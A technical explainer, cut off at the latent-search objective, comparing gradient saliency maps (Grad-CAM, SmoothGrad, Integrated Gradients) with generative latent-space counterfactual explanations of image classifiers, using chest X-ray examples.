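# Explaining image classifiers by searching a generative model's latent space, compared with gradient saliency maps

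## What the two kinds of explanation show and what access they need

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, usually with a number for how well the label fits. Most current image classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why the network made a particular decision. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a trained classifier one decision at a time. The more common kind produces a saliency map, an image-shaped array that scores each pixel or region by its importance for the decision. The other kind uses a second trained model, which generates realistic images, to find an image close to the original that the classifier labels differently.

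Both kinds of explanation address the practical worry that a classifier can be right for a bad reason. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists saw explanations of a chest X-ray classifier, and one came to believe that the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs by the chest tube. Chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs, so a classifier that relies on them would do well on test images and fail on untreated patients.

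### One X-ray explained in two ways

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) built a 121-layer network that takes an X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia and a heat map laid over the image. They report that for a patient with infection in the left lower and right upper lobes, the network picked out both places. The map shows a doctor where the evidence lies, but the doctor still has to work out what about those regions raised the probability.

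In *GANterfactual* (2022), Mertes, Huber and colleagues explained their own pneumonia classifier by generating images. They trained a pair of networks to turn any X-ray into a similar one with the opposite label. Given an X-ray labelled "pneumonia", the output shows much the same chest with less of the whitish haze in the lungs, and the classifier labels it healthy. This output is a counterfactual image, which is a generated image close to the original that receives a different label. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 work on retinal scans, also requires the changes to be "minimal, realistic and meaningful".

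Making the image has to involve the classifier. When Mertes and colleagues trained the same networks on healthy and diseased X-rays alone, only 37.75% of the resulting images changed the classifier's label. This share, called the flip rate, rose to 94.68% when the training goal included the classifier's output. It was 99.77% for X-rays of healthy lungs and 87.19% for X-rays of diseased ones, so about one attempt in eight failed in the direction that matters for the example.

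### Scores, gradients and latent spaces

A classifier's score is the number it assigns to a class for a given image. The score may be a probability, as in CheXNet, or the raw number the network computes before converting it to a probability. The label is the class with the highest score, or the class whose score passes a threshold.

The gradient lists how fast the score rises or falls when each pixel is brightened very slightly. One backward pass through the neural network's layers computes all these rates, and developers use the same operation to train the network. Drawing the absolute values of the rates as an image gives a simple saliency map.

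CheXNet's heat map is a different type, a class activation map. The late layers of an image network produce feature maps, small grids that record where in the image a pattern occurs. A class activation map adds these grids together with weights for one class. The result is coarse because a small grid is stretched over the full image. In two of the networks explained in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the grid measures 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM, a version of this method that takes the weights from gradients, is still in everyday use on chest X-rays. For *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier published in May 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and found the focus wholly or partly on the lung or chest region in 93%, with visible attention to image artifacts in 9%. All 100 maps came from correctly classified X-rays, so the results probably look better than they would if misclassified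 X-rays were included.

The gradient can also be used to alter the image directly, by changing every pixel in the direction that lowers the pneumonia score until the label flips, but the resulting picture looks the same as the original. This is the standard method for an adversarial attack, a change too small to see that fools the classifier. Cohen and colleagues describe their goal as the exact opposite of such an attack, and they achieve it by never editing pixels directly.

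Latent-space methods edit a latent code rather than pixels. This code is a short vector from which a generator, a trained image-making model, produces an image, and the latent space is the space of all such vectors. The generator used by Cohen and colleagues is the second half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an X-ray to 4,608 numbers and a decoder rebuilds the X-ray from them. The rebuilt image, called the reconstruction, never matches the original perfectly, so a fair comparison sets the altered image beside the reconstruction. Because the decoder has learned only from X-rays, a modest change to the code tends to produce another plausible X-ray, with a larger heart or a clearer lung, whereas a similarly modest change made directly to the pixels would produce invisible noise.

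Latent search looks for codes that decode to images for which the classifier gives a chosen output. Cohen and colleagues move the code along the gradient of the classifier's score, decode images at several points along the way, and join them into a short video. A search can also keep the label fixed. It then returns exemplars, which are generated images that all receive the same label, such as "pneumonia", and show the range of images the classifier accepts under that label.

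Four kinds of generator come up repeatedly. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a narrow distribution of possible codes for each image, and training pushes these distributions towards one standard bell-shaped distribution, which leaves fewer regions of the latent space that decode to nonsense. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) trains one so that some of the code's numbers change the classifier's output while the rest only describe the image. An adversarial autoencoder organises its latent space by training a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws, and training the encoder to make the two hard to distinguish. A generative adversarial network (GAN) applies the same method to images, with a discriminator trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. A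 plain GAN has no encoder, so explaining a particular X-ray first requires finding a code that reproduces it. A diffusion autoencoder uses the code to guide a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise over many steps.

The choice of generator affects what an explanation can show, because a latent search cannot reveal a feature that the generator cannot produce. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) uses GANs because autoencoders tend to lose detail in complex images. Some developers fit the generator to the classifier from the start. For chest X-rays, *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) uses a method based on StylEx, a framework that builds a latent space for one particular classifier.

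### Maps without gradients

Saliency maps can also be made without gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's score at each position, a method called occlusion. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) covered the image with many random masks and averaged the masks, weighting each by the score its masked image received. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which greys out random sets of superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates the classifier near this one image.

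All three need only queries, which means submitting an image to the classifier and reading its output. Occlusion can work even when that output is only a label. Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the most probable label for each position of the covering square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the label to "tennis ball".

None of these methods uses a generator, so their altered images are less realistic. An X-ray with a grey square in the middle of a lung resembles nothing in the training data, so a drop in the score may come from the missing part of the lung or from the unfamiliar square. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) gives this implausibility as its reason for using a GAN.

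### What "model-agnostic" should mean

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues clearly defined a "model-agnostic" explainer as one that can explain any model by treating it as a black box. They applied LIME to a support vector machine, random forests and an image network. Later authors have used both "model-agnostic" and "black box" much more loosely.

Singla and colleagues (2020) call their method, Progressive Exaggeration, model-agnostic, but it needs the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the input. The method trains a GAN to strengthen or weaken, in small steps, whatever in an image drives the classifier's score. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues put "black-box classifiers" in their title but state explicitly that the classifier must supply class probabilities and a gradient. Cohen and colleagues say their method can explain "an arbitrary classifier", provided the classifier is differentiable.

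GANterfactual seems to need access to the classifier's gradients during training, although Mertes and colleagues describe it as model-agnostic and state only one requirement, a two-class classifier that returns a probability for each class. The loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, includes the classifier's output on each generated image. Mertes and colleagues minimise it with a standard gradient-based optimiser, which normally involves sending gradients back through the classifier. A hospital that could only submit X-rays to a vendor's server and read the probabilities would very likely be unable to train GANterfactual as described.

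Calling gradient saliency maps model-agnostic in the looser sense is partly justified, because a gradient with respect to the input exists for any differentiable network, whatever its layers. This is an advantage over methods tied to one architecture, but "architecture-independent" would describe it better. In the sections that follow, "model-agnostic" means usable on any classifier through black-box access, including one that is not a neural network. Black-box access means being able to submit images and read the outputs, whether scores or only labels, and nothing else. White-box access includes the weights, activations and gradients.

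LIME can explain a random forest, but Progressive Exaggeration cannot, because it needs a usable gradient from the classifier. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, so its score moves in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Someone who can see only a differentiable classifier's scores could estimate a gradient by changing each number of the latent code slightly in turn, but for a code of 4,608 numbers, each step of the search would take more than 4,600 queries.

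The table sorts the methods by the least access that each one needs. Every row also permits whatever stands in the rows above it.

| Access to the classifier | Maps it permits | Generated images it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Occlusion, as a map of changed labels; LIME with a yes/no output | Latent search that checks each candidate for the target label |
| Scores | Occlusion, RISE and LIME on probabilities | Latent search that ranks candidates by score |
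| Gradients with respect to the input | Plain gradient maps | Latent Shift, the method of Cohen and colleagues; Progressive Exaggeration; the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues; very probably the training of GANterfactual |
| Activations and weights inside the network | Grad-CAM; class activation maps, if the final layers have the right form | No method named so far needs this |
| Right to retrain | Class activation maps for networks with other final layers | No method named so far needs this |

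The top two rows describe black-box access, and only methods in those rows can be model-agnostic. The order of the lower rows is a little artificial. Score-CAM, for example, needs activations but no gradients. It uses a network's activation maps as masks and measures how each one affects the score, and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classes it as gradient-free.

The last row may be misleading, because an original class activation map requires a network that averages each late feature map to one number and passes these numbers straight to the output. A network built differently needs new final layers and must be retrained. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raised the error of VGG-16, a well-known network, on the ImageNet photographs from 30.38% to 33.40%. The map then explains the retrained network rather than the original.

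Searching a latent space requires a generator trained on roughly the right kind of images, though these need not be the classifier's training images. Alipour and colleagues use GANs that other people trained on other data. This helps an outside auditor who has no access to the developer's training images.

### Three tests and two different questions

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier responds to. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly or someone reruns the method. Resource use is the number of queries and the computing time, including the time to train a generator if the method needs one.

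These tests are awkward to apply to both kinds of explanation because a map and an altered image are used to answer different questions. Elisha and colleagues separate pointwise questions ("Why husky?") from contrastive ones ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). They count Grad-CAM among the pointwise methods because it marks the regions that support a label without comparing that label to an alternative. A counterfactual image is contrastive because it shows one change that would have turned the classifier's output from "pneumonia" to "healthy". Other such changes may exist, and the classifier may rely on evidence that this one did not alter.

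Pneumonia illustrates the gap well because it appears on an X-ray mainly as haze, which is a matter of texture. A map that highlights the lower left lung would look the same whether the classifier reacted to haze or to a tube there. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME has a similar limit, giving the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone does not belong to any particular superpixel, so no choice of superpixels can explain the label, but an altered photograph could show the colours restored.

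The two kinds of explanation overlap. Some newer saliency methods produce contrastive maps, and altered images can be converted into a map. Cohen and colleagues find the largest change at each pixel, relative to the reconstruction, across the sequence of images from their search and draw these changes as a heat map. They can then score this map against gradient maps on the same X-rays. The conversion keeps only the size of each change, so a reader can't tell whether that part of the lung grew lighter or darker.

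## Computing gradient saliency and class activation maps

Two people can correctly compute quite different gradient maps for the same X-ray and classifier. The methods differ in where they take the derivative of the class score, how many times they compute it, and what they multiply it by. Users also make their own choices, such as whether to keep the minus signs, and the finished heat map usually doesn't show these choices.

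### The plain gradient

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight is a fair measure of the pixel's importance. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this idea over to neural networks. A network's score $S_c$ for class $c$ is not linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

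$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour image. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values, keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and draw the result as a map. A bright point marks a pixel where a tiny change in brightness would change the score a lot, which doesn't necessarily mean that the pixel produced the label.

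The user first has to choose what to differentiate. A classifier with several classes usually turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Simonyan and colleagues use the raw score. They give their reason when describing a sister technique, which generates a typical image of a class: a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Differentiating the softmax shows what this does to a map:

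$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The sum includes every rival class, so a map of the probability partly shows what favours class $c$ over the others. The bracket also shrinks towards zero as $P_c$ approaches 1, so a very confident classifier gives a nearly blank map, and rescaling that map may make rounding errors visible. For a classifier with a single output, like CheXNet, the choice makes no visible difference to a plain gradient map, because the two gradients differ only by the same constant factor at every pixel.

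The gradient's sign probably matters more for X-rays than for photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017, *SmoothGrad*) found that taking absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. They suspect that the sign depends on context in these images, since brightening a ball raises its class score if the ball is white on a dark background but lowers it if the ball is dark on a bright one. The handwritten digits in their data are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. X-rays seem closer to the digits, because brightness has a roughly fixed physical meaning. A signed map could show where more haze would raise the pneumonia score and where it would lower it.

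When a saliency map comes out almost entirely black, it is usually because a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and scaling the colours to fit them makes the other pixels too dark to see. Smilkov and colleagues prevent this by capping the values at the 99th percentile.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value gives a different map:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

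In a linear classifier, the product of a pixel's gradient and its value is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. Two pixels with a weight of 2 and values of 0.9 and 0.1 look identical on a plain gradient map, but they add 1.8 and 0.2. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product a reasonable starting point for deep networks too, although there it is no longer the pixel's exact contribution to the score.

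A pixel with the value zero can never appear on this map. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If zero stands for black, the map leaves out the ball even when the classifier correctly recognises it. The map could miss a collapsed lung for the same reason, because the escaped air around the lung looks dark on an X-ray. Preprocessing also affects which pixels disappear. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, and for such a network the map leaves out pixels of average brightness.

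The product also looks sharper than the gradient, but some of that sharpness comes from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge on the map even where the gradient has none. Showing the gradient alone beside the product makes these added edges visible.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image gradually, by so little that a person could not tell the first version from the last. The classifier labelled every version correctly, but the derivatives of its score with respect to a single pixel swung sharply. Part of the reason is the ReLU, a common building block of image networks, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. The derivative can jump wherever a ReLU's input crosses zero.

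SmoothGrad averages the jumps away. The user adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map $M_c$, repeats this $n$ times and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The result describes the classifier's average sensitivity around the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this makes it slightly less local than the plain gradient.

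Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) similarly uses 5 to 20% noise and about 50 samples. Little change beyond 50 samples is expected, because if the errors are independent, averaging 50 samples shrinks them about sevenfold and averaging 100 shrinks them only tenfold. Too little noise leaves speckle in the map, and too much obscures the shape of the object. With too few samples, a second run gives a visibly different map.

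The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. The formula of Smilkov and colleagues averages the signed gradients. Taking absolute values first keeps much of the fluctuation that averaging should remove. For example, if a pixel's gradients in three noisy copies of the image are +3, −3 and +1, their mean is about 0.3, but the mean of their absolute values is about 2.3.

The evidence that SmoothGrad improves maps is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found its maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients, meaning that the highlights stayed on the object. They admit that the speckle in plain gradient maps could accurately reflect how the network decides. If it does, SmoothGrad hides part of that process. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, published eight years later, leaves the question open.

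### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Suppose that a classifier's score is $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure the haze in two parts of a lung. A value of 1 in either part is enough for the full score of 1. At $x = (1, 1)$ the sum is 2, so the score has saturated and a small change to either input doesn't affect it. The gradient is therefore zero for both inputs, although the haze is the only reason for the label.

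| Method, at $x = (1, 1)$ | Value for $x_1$ | Value for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad with noise of 0.2 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

SmoothGrad does not help because a noisy copy has a gradient only if the noise pulls the sum from 2 to below 1, which happens in about one in 5,000 copies at this noise level. Occlusion fails too, although it uses no gradients, because covering one patch leaves the other visible.

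Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, gets round the flat region by starting somewhere else. The user picks a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image and collects the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

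Here $F$ is the classifier's output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the line travelled. In the example, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum is $2\alpha$. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 1 gives 0.5 for each input.

The two values add up to 1, the change in $f$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, a property they call completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) explains that completeness lets a reader treat each value as a share of the change in the output. None of the gradient methods above guarantees completeness.

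Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. With five points in the example, only those at 0.2 and 0.4 fall on the slope, so each input gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and they advise users to check the total and add points if the error is too large. A very nonlinear network may need more, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

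The shares can add up to the right total and still be wrong. If the score were $x_1 x_2$ instead, so that both patches had to be present, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) would again give 0.5 to each. The map looks the same whether either patch is enough or both are necessary, and a doctor would want to know which. Running the classifier on an altered X-ray with one patch cleared would distinguish the two cases.

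The split also depends on a convention. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives half to each. They call the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Their main argument for the straight line is symmetry: no other method that adds up gradients along a single path always gives equal shares to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

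The signs of Integrated Gradients values are also worth keeping. On a retinal scan, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them, and concluded that the network was responding to the boundary. Taking absolute values would have hidden this difference by making the edges and interior of a lesion look like one bright spot.

### Choosing the baseline

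The baseline is usually a black image, which Sundararajan and colleagues used for both photographs and retinal scans. They ask that the classifier give the baseline a score near zero and that the baseline contain no signal of its own. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could invisibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the classifier's "elephant" score was zero. A map computed with that baseline could show traces of the microscope.

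A black baseline, like gradient times input, gives little or no credit to a dark sign of disease, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the image is as black as the baseline. A white baseline would cause the same problem in bright areas. An image of pure noise could also serve as a baseline, since it contains no object, but Sundararajan and colleagues say that black may give cleaner edges. That advantage concerns appearance and matters little when the finding itself is dark.

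Preprocessing can lead a user to choose the wrong baseline. If a network expects images centred on zero, an array of zeros is a grey image rather than a black one. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* lists invariance to such shifts among the axioms it discusses, but the invariance holds only if the user shifts the baseline along with the image.

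In *medXGAN*, Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues (2022) call the choice of baseline an open problem. For medical scans, they propose using a generated image of the same anatomy without the disease. Someone without a generator can at least try two or three reasonable baselines. If a region is highlighted with only one of them, that baseline is probably responsible.

### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation maps for networks that end with global average pooling, the step that reduces each feature map to one number. Write $f_k(p)$ for the value of feature map $k$ in grid cell $p$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects this map to class $c$. The network combines the feature maps only after pooling them. Combining them first, one cell at a time, gives the same class score:

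$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(p), \qquad S_c = \sum_p M_c(p)$$

The class activation map $M_c$ comes from reordering the sums in the class score, with the weights absorbing the division that turns a sum into an average. The map's cells add up to the class score, apart from a constant offset that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. The map therefore describes the network's last step exactly. It is less exact about which parts of the image contributed to the score, because each cell depends on a wider area than the square it covers.

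Once the network is trained, the user can choose little except the class. The size of the grid matters more, but developers fix it before training. The image network GoogLeNet ends in a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Zhou and colleagues removed its last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid and retrained it. The localisation error, the share of images where either the label or the box drawn from the map is wrong, fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, while the classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

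### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM replaces the trained weights with averaged gradients, so it needs no particular final layers. Selvaraju and colleagues differentiate the class score $y^c$, before the softmax, with respect to every cell of a feature map $A^k$, and average over the $Z$ cells. The averages serve as weights, and a ReLU removes whatever is negative in the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

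On a network that ends with global average pooling, these weights equal the trained ones up to a constant factor, so the two methods produce the same map apart from the ReLU.

If two feature maps, [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [1, 0]], have weights 0.5 and −0.2, their weighted sum is [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1.0]]. The ReLU replaces the negative values with zeros, giving [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.0]]. The finished map therefore doesn't show that the top right cell counted quite strongly against the class.

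Discarding such cells makes sense if the aim is to find the object, since Selvaraju and colleagues' localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98% without the ReLU. Someone who wants to know what counts against pneumonia needs the negative part, and can get it by reversing the sign of the gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, but it is a map and involves no altered image. The reversal also helps with a classifier that has only a pneumonia score, because the ordinary map for a healthy X-ray may be blank or nearly blank, while the reversed map shows what supports "healthy".

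Averaging the gradients can give a region the wrong sign. Suppose the gradients behind the weight of −0.2 were [[−0.5, 0.1], [0.1, −0.5]]. The second feature map is active only in the top right and bottom left, where the gradient is positive, so slightly more activity there would raise the score. But Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by −0.2 and so counts them as evidence against the class.

The user also chooses the layer and the colour scale. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer and found that localisation became steadily worse in earlier layers, which respond to small local patterns. For the colour scale, most plotting code divides each map by its own maximum, so even a class with almost no support gets a bright red spot. Selvaraju and colleagues used the raw maximum to judge whether a class was present in the image, so that value may be worth printing beside the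 map.

### Why the maps are smooth but coarse

The 14 by 14 grid of VGG-16 has 196 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring cells, giving nearer ones more weight. In the example above, the centre of the enlarged map gets the mean of the four cells, 0.375, although none of them has that value. The soft contours of a Grad-CAM map come from this interpolation and do not indicate precision.

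Grad-CAM performs worst on thin objects. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues found that it failed to highlight some bicycles, and they suspect its low resolution was the cause. Dravid and colleagues warn that in medical images, a broad highlight can cover a small sign of disease by chance and give false confidence that the classifier found it.

Selvaraju and colleagues add detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a map from guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient by discarding negative values as it passes back through the network. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog", so although the product looks precise, only the coarse part from the enlarged map depends much on the class.

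### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through attention layers, which update each token with a weighted mix of the others. It has no convolutional feature maps. Many designs add a class token that belongs to no patch and predict the label from that token alone.

Methods that differentiate with respect to pixels work unchanged on vision transformers, but Grad-CAM needs the tokens rearranged into a grid. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel image gives 196 tokens, which the user can lay out 14 by 14, treating each component of the token vectors as one feature map. If the network reads the label only from the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last attention layer no longer affect the score, and the map comes out blank. The user then has to take the tokens from before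 that layer. Even so, the map's locations are less certain than in a convolutional network, because attention can move information between distant patches from the first layer on.

The other approach uses attention weights. Elisha and colleagues (2026) list attention rollout, which combines these weights across layers, and Transformer Attribution, which passes relevance back from a chosen class. Rollout never uses the class score, so it produces the same map whether the class is "husky" or "shih-tzu". Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) objected, about a different kind of network, that attention is only one of several ways an input can affect an output. This also applies to transformers, which carry information past each attention layer through shortcut connections.

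Elisha and colleagues describe a third method, Iterated Integrated Attributions, as state of the art for both convolutional networks and transformers. Oren Barkan is an author of both their paper and the one introducing the method, so the praise needs some discounting. The method extends Integrated Gradients by integrating over layers inside the network as well as over the image. Elisha and colleagues also note that some transformer methods produce dense maps with few zeros, so a cut-off that suits a Grad-CAM map may not suit these.

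### The case for reading the classifier directly

All of these maps are computed from the classifier itself at the image being explained, without a second model. As long as the score has not saturated, a gradient can therefore respond to a chest tube, a scanner's printed label or a pattern too faint for a person to see, even if a generator could not reproduce it.

Gradient saliency and class activation maps also need no further training. A developer with white-box access can use them to explain an image as soon as the classifier is finished, even in a field with too few images to train a good generator.

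Apart from the noise in SmoothGrad, the calculations are deterministic, so an auditor can check a published map by recomputing it from the same weights, image and settings, allowing for rounding. Someone can still manipulate a map by making small changes to the image, and reproducing a map does not show that it depends on what the classifier has learned. Researchers test this dependence by randomising the weights.

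Methods that use only derivatives with respect to pixels also have an advantage that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every possible image also get the same map, even if their layers are arranged differently. Grad-CAM lacks this guarantee because it depends on an internal layer. An auditor comparing two versions of a classifier may therefore see different Grad-CAM maps even though both versions give the same output for every image.

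## Preparing a generator and searching its latent space for one image

A latent search uses the generator to produce every explanation, so it is easy to mistake the generator's errors for facts about the classifier. Most of the work is therefore in preparing and checking the generator, since the search itself is a short program.

### Choosing and training the generator

An autoencoder is the easiest generator to start with, because it comes with its own encoder and is less likely than a GAN to fail in training. Cohen and colleagues trained one on four large collections of chest X-rays, without using a classifier, and then used it to explain three classifiers. Because the classifiers share one autoencoder, differences between their explanations of the same X-ray can't be due to different generators.

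The user has to decide how long the latent code should be. When Cohen and colleagues used a long code to explain the label "enlarged heart", the images changed in spots near the heart, but the heart's size did not clearly vary. Shorter codes let them control the size, but codes that were too short lost small structures such as ribs. They chose a length of 4,608 numbers, mostly by looking at the results. Maps made with longer codes overlapped better with the regions experts had marked, although the images were less useful as explanations. Cohen and colleagues also suspect that the end of training, which improves only small details, makes large features harder to control. A low reconstruction error is therefore not enough reason to prefer one generator over another.

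Preparing a generator takes more care when the signs of disease are subtle. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced StylEx, compares an ordinary GAN with one whose training includes the classifier. StylEx changes attributes, single numbers inside the generator that each tend to control one visible feature. The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose label flipped after changes to at most ten attributes.

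| Classifier | Ordinary GAN | Classifier included in training |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age of a face | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender of a face | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Retina with or without diabetic swelling | 0.0% | 100% |

The classifier makes almost no difference to training for faces. For retinas, the ordinary GAN produced only images that the classifier labelled healthy, so searching its latent space could not have shown a sign of the disease.

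StylEx gives the generator the classifier's output as an extra input. It also penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs on the original image and on its reconstruction, and training with that penalty normally requires the classifier's gradients. Each new classifier also needs a new generator, which *LeapFactual* (2025) calls "a costly and complex process". Someone with only black-box access to the classifier has to rely on the training images instead, which should include plenty of diseased cases.

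Training can fail when the image collection is small and its classes are uneven in size. Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, had 25,331 photographs in eight classes of very different sizes. When they trained an adversarial autoencoder in the usual way, it suffered from mode collapse, meaning it returned the same few images for almost any code. They solved this by training first on images of 7 by 7 pixels and doubling the size five times, to 224 by 224, adding new layers at each stage. They also added noise to the training images and had the discriminator reject batches of images that were too similar.

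### Finding the latent code and checking the reconstruction

With an autoencoder, one pass through the encoder gives the latent code of a real image. With a plain GAN, the user starts from an arbitrary code and adjusts it by gradient descent until the generated image matches the real one. This uses gradients only from the generator, so it works with black-box access to the classifier. StylEx avoids this search for each image by training an encoder alongside its GAN. It measures the match by pixel differences, which tend to favor blurry images when used alone, and by a perceptual distance, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two images.

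The next step is to submit the reconstruction to the classifier. Suppose that an X-ray gets a pneumonia score of 0.93. Its reconstruction looks right but scores only 0.71, and the search then finds a counterfactual image that scores 0.20. Someone who compares the counterfactual with the original will credit the visible change with a fall of 0.73:

$$0.93 - 0.20 = \underbrace{(0.93 - 0.71)}_{\text{reconstruction: } 0.22} + \underbrace{(0.71 - 0.20)}_{\text{search: } 0.51}$$

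The reconstruction accounts for 0.22 of the fall, or about 30%, before the search changes anything. The autoencoder probably smoothed away something the classifier uses, perhaps the fine texture of the haze, and the counterfactual can't show what it was. Subtracting the reconstruction from the original at least shows where the two differ.

If the reconstruction had scored 0.45, its label would already have flipped at a threshold of 0.5 before the search began. Counting the image as a success would then inflate the flip rate. It is safest to print all three scores under every explanation.

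A user should also run the check on a few hundred images before explaining any of them, and record how often the label stays the same and how much the score changes. These images must not come from the generator's training set, which it may reconstruct much more accurately than new images. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) reports that its autoencoder had a typical pixel error of 20.26 on small colour photographs used in training and 45.12 on others, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255.

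The results should also be reported separately for each class. Metta and colleagues reported errors ranging from 0.08 for the most common kind of skin lesion to 0.24 for the rarest. An average over all lesions would mostly reflect the common ones, while a doctor may care more about a rare cancer.

Measuring pixel error can't replace checking the reconstruction with the classifier. The classifier's score may stay the same when the whole reconstruction is slightly too dark, but change when a nearly perfect reconstruction is missing the one faint line that the label depended on.

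### The search objective

Most latent searches minimise a sum of two terms, one for the classifier's output and one for the distance from the original. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) traces the gradient-based version to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) and gives a general form of the objective. With a squared error for the classifier's output, and with distances measured from the reconstruction, it reads:

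$$\min_{z}\; \big(C(G(z)) - y^{+}\big)^2 + \lambda\, d\big(G(z), G(z_0)\big)$$

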